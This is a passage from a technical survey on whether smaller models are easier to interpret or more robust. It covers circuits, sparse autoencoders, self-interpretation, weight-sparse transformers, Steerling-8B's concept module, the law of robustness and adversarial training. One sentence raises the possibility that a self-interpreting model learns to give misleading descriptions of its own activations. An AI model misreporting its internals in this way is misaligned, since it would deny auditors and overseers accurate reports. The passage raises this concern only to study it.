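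A network can also look unreadable because researchers are using the wrong tool. Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication found a dense mix of all possible step sizes and suggested that the method was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mix looked dense because those analyses used a mathematical transform suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, the same kind of network looks sparse and orderly. The network multiplies by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. For example, when numbers wrap at 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

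These results don't transfer directly to large models that do similar sums. According to *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition to handle several wrap-around tasks. That mechanism relies on 28 of the 14,336 neurons in one layer. A large model can therefore contain a mechanism small enough to study, but it may differ from the one researchers found in a tiny network.

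### How well people can read single units in vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) directly tested how well people understand units from nine image classifiers, to find out whether units become clearer as networks grow. The classifiers ranged from GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The researchers thought larger models might have clearer units because having more units reduces the need for superposition.

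The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images and had to say which activated the unit more, so guessing would score 50%. In one version of the task the example images were real photographs, and in the other they were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as much as possible. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 of them judged each unit.

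With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time whichever model the units came from, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Model size made no clear difference over a 13-fold range. Two designs trained on 400 million images were also no easier to interpret than the same designs trained on about a million. None of the newer models scored higher than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower. With synthetic images, scores were lower overall, and models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower.

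The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the test images were the most extreme in the collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images with two of the models, scores dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, scores fell almost to chance.

GoogLeNet may have had a small advantage. The researchers drew its units only from the last layers of each block, and the method for making synthetic images had been developed mainly on GoogLeNet, although they retuned it for each model. The lack of any trend among the other models is therefore stronger evidence than GoogLeNet's lead. The test would also miss any feature that is spread over many units instead of lining up with one.

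The study suggests that networks don't become clearer as they get larger or smaller. Smaller networks still have fewer units to check. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They conclude that developers who want readable units will have to design for them, for instance by changing how they train the network.

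### Circuits in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2023) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. The circuit helps the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name.

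In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for such circuits in a controlled family of models called Pythia. The models they studied had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so even the largest was smaller than many that now run on a laptop. The models learned each task after similar amounts of training text, and the same algorithms and types of component often appeared at different sizes, though the circuits in larger models tended to have more parts. Researchers can therefore learn something about a large model by studying a small one, but tracing every part of the larger model's circuits still takes more work.

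*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test on a much larger model, showed that finding the relevant parts of the model was easier than explaining what they compute. The paper studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, gets from knowing the right answer to a multiple-choice question to naming the right letter. Standard techniques picked out a small set of components that produce the letter. Some attention heads seemed to track an answer's position in the list, such as "the third item". Simplifying these heads greatly didn't hurt performance on ordinary questions, but when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the explanation covered only part of what the heads did.

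One advantage of general models here is that different tasks can share parts. *Artificial Unintelligence?* cites a 2024 study in which the circuits for the name task and for recalling an object's color shared 78% of their attention heads. The researchers fixed errors on one task by editing four of the shared heads. If such sharing is common, the work of understanding a model grows more slowly than the number of tasks it can do.

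### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

If superposition spreads features across units, researchers need a way to recover the directions. Most have used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the entries used,

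where a larger λ forces it to use fewer entries at a time. Given enough data from the pentagon network, it should recover the five arrows even though the activations have only two dimensions.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), from the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a one-layer language model and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of which people could interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method also produces readable features in a large model. It used dictionaries with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced that feature to stay on, the model described itself as the bridge.

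The list of features was incomplete, however. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Researchers know how many features a toy network should have, but nobody knows the number for a commercial model, so nobody can say what share of the model the readable features cover.

Circuit tracing goes further by following how features affect one another as the model produces an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about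 a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only part of the mechanism.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's history of the field, describes a loss of confidence by 2024 and 2025. Methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and teams that mapped the same model reported different results. The Claude studies show that "failed" is too strong. Still, researchers can at least try to explain how a tiny network handles every input, which nobody can do with a commercial model.

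### Whether explanations get better as models grow

Researchers can't label millions of features by hand, so they have a language model read the text that activates each feature and write a short description. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether such labels hold across languages in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. If a label describes a meaning, the feature should also respond when the same sentence appears in Serbian. Features with such labels missed the meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, which a person couldn't tell from reading the labels. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script, although one script is an exact letter-by-letter conversion of the other.

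Karne also measured how much the active features overlap when a sentence is translated, written in a different script or reworded. The overall pattern was similar in models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so even the smallest model had features that respond to meaning in more than one language.

The clearest recent evidence that explanations improve with model size comes from a method in which a model describes its own activations. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) inserts a vector from inside a model into a prompt that asks the same model what the vector means. Without training, the answers are fluent but often wrong. For example, the model described a feature that responds to event-handling code as "a small hill or mound of earth".

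The researchers therefore trained a small adapter that adjusts the vector before it enters the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The simplest version multiplies the vector by one number and adds a fixed vector, which takes 4,097 parameters for a model with 8 billion. With an adapter, the model described the same feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". To score a description, they had a model write text to match it and checked whether the feature became active. The description produced with the adapter scored 100%, while the feature's existing automatic label scored 2%.

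The table gives average scores for two Llama models.

| Source of the description | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Existing automatic labels | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Model's own description, no training | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Model's own description, simplest adapter | 59.2% | 66.8% |

The existing labels were no better for the larger model, but its own descriptions were better. The comparison is rough because the two sets of features came from different layers and different sparse autoencoders.

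A second experiment used four models from the Qwen family, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Pepper and colleagues took activations from prompts about particular topics and tested whether each model's description of them pointed to the right topic. Larger models have more knowledge and produce better text, which alone could raise their scores. To account for this, the researchers also had each model describe every topic without naming it, as in the game Taboo, and scored those descriptions the same way. The Taboo scores leveled off at the middle sizes. Scores for trained self-interpretation started lower but kept rising up to 72 billion parameters, so the gap narrowed. Without training, the right topic was among the 100 closest matches less than 2% of the time at every size.

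This is good evidence that one useful tool works better on larger models. It doesn't show that their internals are simpler, because the model is explaining itself. A larger model may represent topics more clearly, or it may be better at reading the inserted vector, and the Taboo comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Users of the method also have to rely on the model's account of itself. Pepper and colleagues warn that a model might learn to give misleading descriptions, and that checking its descriptions does not show whether they cover everything that matters for safety.

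### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, a founder of the field, once suggested that interpretability first falls and then rises as models become more capable, an idea Evan Hubinger described in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In his view, very simple models, such as linear ones, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and closer to human ones. Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people once models surpass human ability.

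His main example was that InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image classifier. InceptionV1 has fewer parameters than AlexNet, which has about 60 million. The conjecture is therefore about capability, and its best-known example gives no reason to prefer a model with more parameters. Zimmermann and colleagues also didn't find the predicted rise in interpretability after GoogLeNet, since the more accurate models in their study were no easier to interpret.

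Nanda doubts that the dip exists in language models. In an exchange reproduced in the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he points out that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post replies that this could still fit the curve if current language models are in the dip and have not yet come out of it. This makes the conjecture hard to test, because almost any decline in interpretability would fit it.

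Olah said in the discussion that people "shouldn't take this graph too seriously". He drew it for a talk in about 2017 to show a vague intuition. He still thinks some image models become harder to understand and then easier. A network with no hidden layer that recognizes handwritten digits is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet is clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. But he calls these observations unsystematic and offers other explanations for them. The middle models may have memorized too much of their training data, they may use more superposition, or the pattern may be specific to vision models. For language models, he thinks superposition matters most, because their features tend to be rarer.

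Some evidence from language suggests that larger models have crisper concepts. The forum post speculates that a larger model would treat "cheese" and the French "fromage" as one concept, while a small model might not. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Karne's results show that such sharing already exists at 1 billion parameters, so any improvement is gradual.

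Another commenter suggests that one side may be measuring how much researchers understand about a model, and the other what share of the model they understand. Researchers can explain nearly everything a tiny language model does, but it does very little. The small part of a large model's behavior that they can explain may still include more abilities than the tiny model has, so the amount they understand could rise with size while the share falls. The larger amount is useful to someone who wants to learn how language models represent meaning. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden fault needs to understand nearly all of the model, and so far researchers have come close to that only with very small networks.

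## Language models trained to be interpretable, from small to large

Most interpretability researchers study finished networks that were not designed to be interpretable. OpenAI and Guide Labs have instead trained language models of several sizes with interpretability as a goal. OpenAI removed most of the connections in its models, and Guide Labs trained its models to express their predictions partly in terms of named concepts. Both companies found that interpretability can improve as models grow, though each used its own measures.

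### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary neural network, nearly all the weights (the parameters that set the strength of each connection) are nonzero. Such a network is called dense. A neuron in it may connect to thousands of others, which makes its role hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others, which discourages superposition.

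To score interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of the model's parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task well. The program switched off a part by freezing its activation at its average value, so that the part no longer carried information about the input. The score was the number of connections in the circuit, averaged across the tasks, and a lower score counts as more interpretable.

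One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. When the model reads the opening mark, a "quote detector" neuron activates for either kind. A "quote type" neuron takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type neuron's value. A positive value leads the model to write a double mark, and a negative value leads it to write a single one.

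A person can follow this circuit almost as easily as a rule list. But the circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The explanation covers what those components do in this task, and they may do other things in other tasks.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The model could still do a task when they switched off everything outside the circuit for that task, but its performance dropped severely when they switched off only the circuit.

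Reading a circuit also helped the researchers predict mistakes. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another list. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as simple ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also got the sparse model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

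Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, and the team chose the three circuits it studied by hand because they looked simple.

### Total weights and nonzero weights

The size of a weight-sparse model can mean its total number of weights, including the zeros, or only the number that are nonzero. Increasing the number of nonzero weights while keeping the total fixed makes the model better at predicting code but makes its circuits larger, which is consistent with the popular belief that smaller models are more interpretable. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed also makes the model better at predicting code, but its circuits get smaller.

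If a layer's width doubles but its number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections on average. There are also more places where training can put each connection.

But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still describes this as a challenge. A chatbot that runs on a laptop has roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

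Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Current chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little time. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the leading models. In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a new model "a downside of our approach" that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

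The researchers would rather use sparse models to learn about dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translated between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write the other type.

### Whether the circuits match the full model

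A small circuit explains a model only if the full model works the same way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) checked this by training similar models on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model did on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was mixed.

However, the pruning program also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 parts was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning had apparently assembled a method that the full model did not use.

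In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori ran the pruning program only on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite gender. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second name alone. Yet in many runs, pruning found only a circuit that failed on the same-gender sentences.

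Drori blames the pruning program, not sparse training itself. The criticism may also apply less strongly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori switched off parts by setting them to zero instead of their average. This made Drori's circuits smaller but possibly less faithful. However, Gao and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's circuits are fully faithful. They say the circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of an average.

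### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all the kinds of text in a model's training data. They did not choose tasks or prune circuits. They set each sampled weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

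To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excluded the vaguest rules. They then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights whose rules reliably passed.

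| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

Drori's two models share an architecture, so sparsity explains the difference between them better than size does. Pythia-70m's weights were not easy to describe, even though the model is tiny by current standards. Part of the difference arises because a single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect, so there is little for a rule to describe.

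The single-weight rules can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model appears to detect numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think more of the weights have a describable role than the test found, because their rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meanings such as whether a phrase refers to a person. However, a successful rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

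### Steerling-8B and its concept module

A model with a concept bottleneck first scores a list of concepts people can recognize, then computes its output from those scores. A bird classifier might score "yellow crown" and "curved beak" before naming the species. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this idea to Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter language model.

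They first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers merged the tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports and sarcasm. They then trained a smaller model to label the training text with these concepts. In a blind test, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted the words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

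The concept module comes after the main network, just before the model scores each possible token. It splits the main network's final activations into three parts:

final activations = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

Each known concept comes from the library and has a learned direction, which the module multiplies by how strongly the concept is present. Unknown concepts work the same way, but the model finds them during training, they have no names, and there are three times as many of them. The residual is whatever remains. A token's score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so it splits exactly into contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual.

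Suppose the model gives the word "goal" a score of 10. The concept of football might contribute 4, other known concepts 2, unknown concepts 3 and the residual 1. A user can see that football mattered most, and a developer can weaken that concept to make the word less likely.

The sum is always exact because the residual is defined as the remainder, so it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless and the residual carried all the useful information. Madsen and colleagues recognize this problem, so they train the model to keep the residual small, and they randomly switch part of it off during training. They also tried removing the residual, but they kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

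### How the four metrics change with scale

Madsen and colleagues measure interpretability in four ways:

- Concept loss measures how far the model's detection of known concepts departs from the labels. Lower is better.
- Independence loss measures how much the known and unknown parts overlap. Lower is better.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts together, instead of the residual. Higher is better.
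- Concept alignment measures whether the words a known concept favors match its name. A language model rates this from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

They trained two kinds of language model with the module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. One kind generates text one token at a time, and the other, which includes Steerling-8B, fills in blanks. For both kinds, all four metrics improved as computing power increased.

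Compute combines parameters with training data, and the researchers also estimated the effect of each separately. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters, while alignment improved mainly with training data. Adding parameters without more training data might therefore do little to make the concepts fit their names.

The module accounts for about 89% of all parameters when the main network has 10 million, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say that this makes the smallest models predict text worse, which exaggerates the improvement with scale. The interpretability metrics could have the same bias. Every model in the comparison also has the same 33,000 concepts, although a small model built to sort insurance claims would need far fewer.

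The researchers found that adding the module made the models slightly worse at predicting text, and that this effect did not grow with scale. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 48% to 67%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 28% to 55% for five similar models. A model therefore doesn't have to be tiny or very weak to be interpretable by this method, but most of the comparison models scored higher.

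### Predictions for the 8-billion-parameter model

Madsen and colleagues used trends from the smaller models to predict Steerling-8B's metrics. The table compares the model's measured values with predictions from compute alone and from parameters and data separately.

| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
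| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the metrics came fairly close to both predictions. The researchers emphasize that the measured independence loss was better than the compute-only prediction. But it was about two and a half times the other prediction, even though that prediction's method fitted the smaller models better.

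Compute alone explained a modest part of the variation among the smaller models, with an R² of 0.49 to 0.75 (1 would be a perfect fit). Treating parameters and data separately raised R² to between 0.62 and 0.94. Neither method precisely predicts what much larger models would achieve. For models like Steerling-8B, the compute-only trend puts the eventual limit for alignment at 3.92, with a 90% interval from about 3.8 to the maximum of 5, so alignment could already be close to its limit or still far below it.

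The measured values also come from a model that had received an extra stage of training, which switched the residual off more often and penalized overlap more thoroughly than the earlier training did. Before this stage, independence loss was 1.91, contribution 85.1% and alignment 3.73. The close match between prediction and measurement is therefore partly due to changes that the smaller models did not share.

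Interpretability also did not improve steadily as Steerling-8B trained. Concept contribution rose from 62% to 85% during the main run, but alignment peaked in the first third, and independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise in independence loss to hiding too much of the text from the model while giving it less help from the correct concept labels.

### What the metrics leave out

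The developers chose the metrics and trained the model directly to reduce concept loss and independence loss. They also trained it to shrink the residual, which raises concept contribution. Better scores on these metrics therefore show some improvement, but not necessarily that the model is more interpretable overall. Madsen and colleagues answer that each metric tests something the module needs in order to work as designed. They included alignment because the main training run does not directly reward it.

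Alignment is therefore the most independent evidence of the four, though the extra training made it less so. One phase of that training inserted a concept into the model and rewarded the model for producing words typical of that concept, which is close to what alignment measures. The effect was probably small, since alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 over the whole stage.

Concept contribution can also give too favorable an impression because it includes unknown concepts. In the "goal" example, the figure would be 90%, although named concepts supplied only 60% of the score. A model could reach 100% without using any concept a person had named. All four metrics require a concept module, so they cannot be used to test whether Steerling-8B is easier to understand than a small ordinary model.

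A concept may also carry information that its name does not describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The module would correctly show how much that concept affected a word, but a reader would not know that gender was involved. To reduce this problem, known as concept leakage, they replaced some of the model's concept scores with the correct labels during the main training run. They phased this out by the end of the extra training, because correct labels are not available when people use the model.

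Changing a concept and watching the output tests more directly whether the concept's name is right. After the main training run, about a third of the tested concepts never activated, no matter how strongly the researchers inserted them. The extra training raised the average score for expressing the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. It also made the text more fluent, though still less fluent than when the researchers asked for the concept in the prompt.

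Madsen and colleagues say their approach does not provide "total mechanistic transparency". The module shows which concepts raised a word's score, but the main network, which still has the layers of an ordinary dense transformer, determines which concepts are present. Rudin's bird classifier had the same limitation.

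## Adversarial robustness and parameter count in theory and in image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels by amounts too small to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. The mathematics and most of the experiments suggest that image classifiers need more parameters to resist such attacks than to label ordinary images. This is contrary to the popular view that a small model should be harder to attack because it has fewer abilities to exploit. But a large network can still be completely defenseless without the right training.

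### Why robustness might need more parameters

A small network may have too few parameters to classify images robustly. If small changes are not to push images across the boundary between two labels, the boundary has to stay some distance from them, and that can make it more complex. The boundary is like a line drawn on a sheet of paper to separate red dots on one side from blue dots on the other, with a few strays near the middle. A fairly simple line can separate the colors if it may pass right beside a dot. If it has to stay a centimeter away from every dot, it may have to wind around the strays, and a winding line takes more numbers to describe.

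The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, so a lower constant means a smoother function. Suppose a model scores a cat photo +1 and a dog photo −1, and chooses the label by the sign of the score. Distances are scaled so that two unrelated photos are a little more than 1 apart. If the model's Lipschitz constant is 1, an attacker has to move a cat photo by at least 1 to bring its score to zero. If the constant is 10, a move of 0.1 may be enough.

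Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models which fit their training data too closely cannot be smooth. Suppose a model has p parameters and n training examples, each made of d numbers, and the labels contain some noise, meaning variation that the inputs cannot predict. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise level, it has memorized some of the noise, and its Lipschitz constant is at least about

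√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. A model with 1.5 million parameters then has a floor of about 10, and one with 150 million has a floor of about 1. Merely fitting 50,000 labels takes only about 50,000 parameters, so a smooth fit takes roughly d times as many.

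The proof is a counting argument. On the high-dimensional data the theorem covers, a smooth function's outputs cluster tightly around their average, so a function chosen before the training data is collected is unlikely to fit labels that are partly random. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, depending on the parameters' values. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the formula.

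The argument counts functions, so it applies however a developer finds the parameters. Distilling a large robust network into a small one therefore doesn't avoid the limit, except for a logarithmic factor. Weights fixed at zero barely count as parameters. Adding zeros to OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers made their circuits smaller, but by this argument it would do little to make them smoother.

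### What the theorem assumes

More parameters allow a model to be smoother, but they don't guarantee that it will be. Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with about nd parameters that fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant near 1. It stores all the training images and raises or lowers the score in a small region around each. It outputs zero almost everywhere else, so it would be useless on new images. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites a proof by Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, are not robust at any size by their measure of sensitivity.

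The theorem also has three main conditions:

- The labels are noisy, and the model fits them more closely than the noise level.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them takes nearly the same value almost all the time. This holds for bell-curve data in many dimensions and for points spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
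- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the output.

A developer can avoid the first condition by stopping training once the error has fallen to the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. A small model can therefore be smooth if it does not fit the difficult examples. In the extreme case, a model gives every image the same label, so no change to an image can alter its output.

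The second condition makes it hard to calculate figures for real data. Photographs are only a small fraction of all possible pixel grids, so Bubeck and Sellke expect that d should be an effective dimension, well below the number of pixels. If CIFAR-10 images varied in only 30 independent ways, 1.5 million parameters would lower the floor to 1. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they assume an effective dimension about a hundredth of the pixel count and arrive at 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks for ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion at the time, so they suggest that such networks may have been too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would require 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed. They call the exercise highly speculative.

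Real data may also contain more extreme values than isoperimetry permits. Peter shows that the same floor holds for a wider class of data if the number of parameters is at most a modest multiple of the number of examples. For larger networks, the guaranteed floor drops to about n√d/p, which is about 2 instead of 10 in the CIFAR-10 example with 1.5 million parameters.

The third condition is necessary for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved, up to a logarithmic factor, an earlier conjecture that the law needs no limit on the weights for two-layer networks. The proof covers networks built from ReLUs or other units whose graphs consist of straight pieces. Each ReLU puts a crease in the network's output where it switches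 on. Creases in different places can't cancel each other, and at any crease the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L. This bounds the creases however large the weights are, so the counting argument still works.

The resulting floor is about √(n/m), where n is the number of examples and m is the number of neurons. With 50,000 examples, the floor is about 10 for 500 neurons and about 1 for 50,000 neurons. Neurons whose creases coincide count only once, so adding such neurons doesn't lower the floor. The conjecture is still open for most other kinds of unit.

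### From scores to labels

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns a model's score, but users of a classifier see only its label. Multiplying every score by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times as large without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. It proves that a classifier that fits noisy labels too closely has a class stability of at most about √(p/nd), so high stability again requires on the order of nd parameters. With one parameter per CIFAR-10 image, the limit is about 0.02, ignoring constants.

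They also trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until each network labeled at least 99% of its training images correctly. Stability rose with width, and on CIFAR-10 it eventually leveled off. The training didn't involve attacks, so width seemed to help by itself. But the wider networks were also more accurate on new images, and in one design even the wider networks labeled only about half of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. The average distance to the boundary can also be large when some images lie close to it, and an attacker would look for those images.

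Developers can instead build smoothness into a network. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. If such a network chooses between two labels by the sign of its score, an image with a score of 0.3 is guaranteed to keep its label under any change smaller than 0.3, and proving this doesn't require a solver. Another method, Lipschitz margin training, encourages scores that are large relative to the network's Lipschitz constant, and von Berg and colleagues cite experiments in which it improved resistance to attack. They also cite a proof that at least one of the most accurate classifiers possible can use a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so in principle smoothness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But by the law of robustness, a small network with this constraint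 cannot also fit noisy labels closely.

### Adversarial training and network size

Most image classifiers that are robust come from adversarial training. Before the network trains on an image, a program searches, usually in about ten steps, for a small change to the image that greatly increases the network's error. The network then trains on the altered image. With this search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

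Early experiments suggested that very small networks can't benefit from adversarial training. In MNIST results that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, as described by Bubeck and Sellke, networks with fewer than about 200,000 parameters labeled roughly 10% of attacked digits correctly, no better than guessing. Accuracy jumped to roughly 90% at about that size and reached 95% at about 3 million parameters. Under the law of robustness, a network would need 1 to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150. That is encouragingly close to the experimental results, but the estimate is too loose to be a real test of the law.

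Researchers now compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In its main test, a set of four attacks called AutoAttack may change each color value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly.

Training affects robustness the most. According to RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 (an image classifier with 36 million parameters) with standard training labels 94.8% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 labels 67.7% of attacked images correctly.

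Size also improves robustness once networks have this training. The leaderboard includes three networks from one 2021 paper, all trained partly on 100 million computer-generated images. The attack success rate in the table is the share of a network's correctly labeled images that it mislabeled after the attacks.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
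|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 87.4% | 58.5% | 33% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 87.5% | 63.4% | 28% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 266 million | 88.7% | 66.1% | 26% |

Accuracy before the attack hardly changed, so it can't explain the improvement. The smallest network has a somewhat different design, but the other two differ only in depth and width. This is good evidence that the extra parameters themselves improve robustness, although a better training method can improve it more. The 36-million-parameter network from 2024 reached 67.7%, beating the 2021 network with seven times as many parameters.

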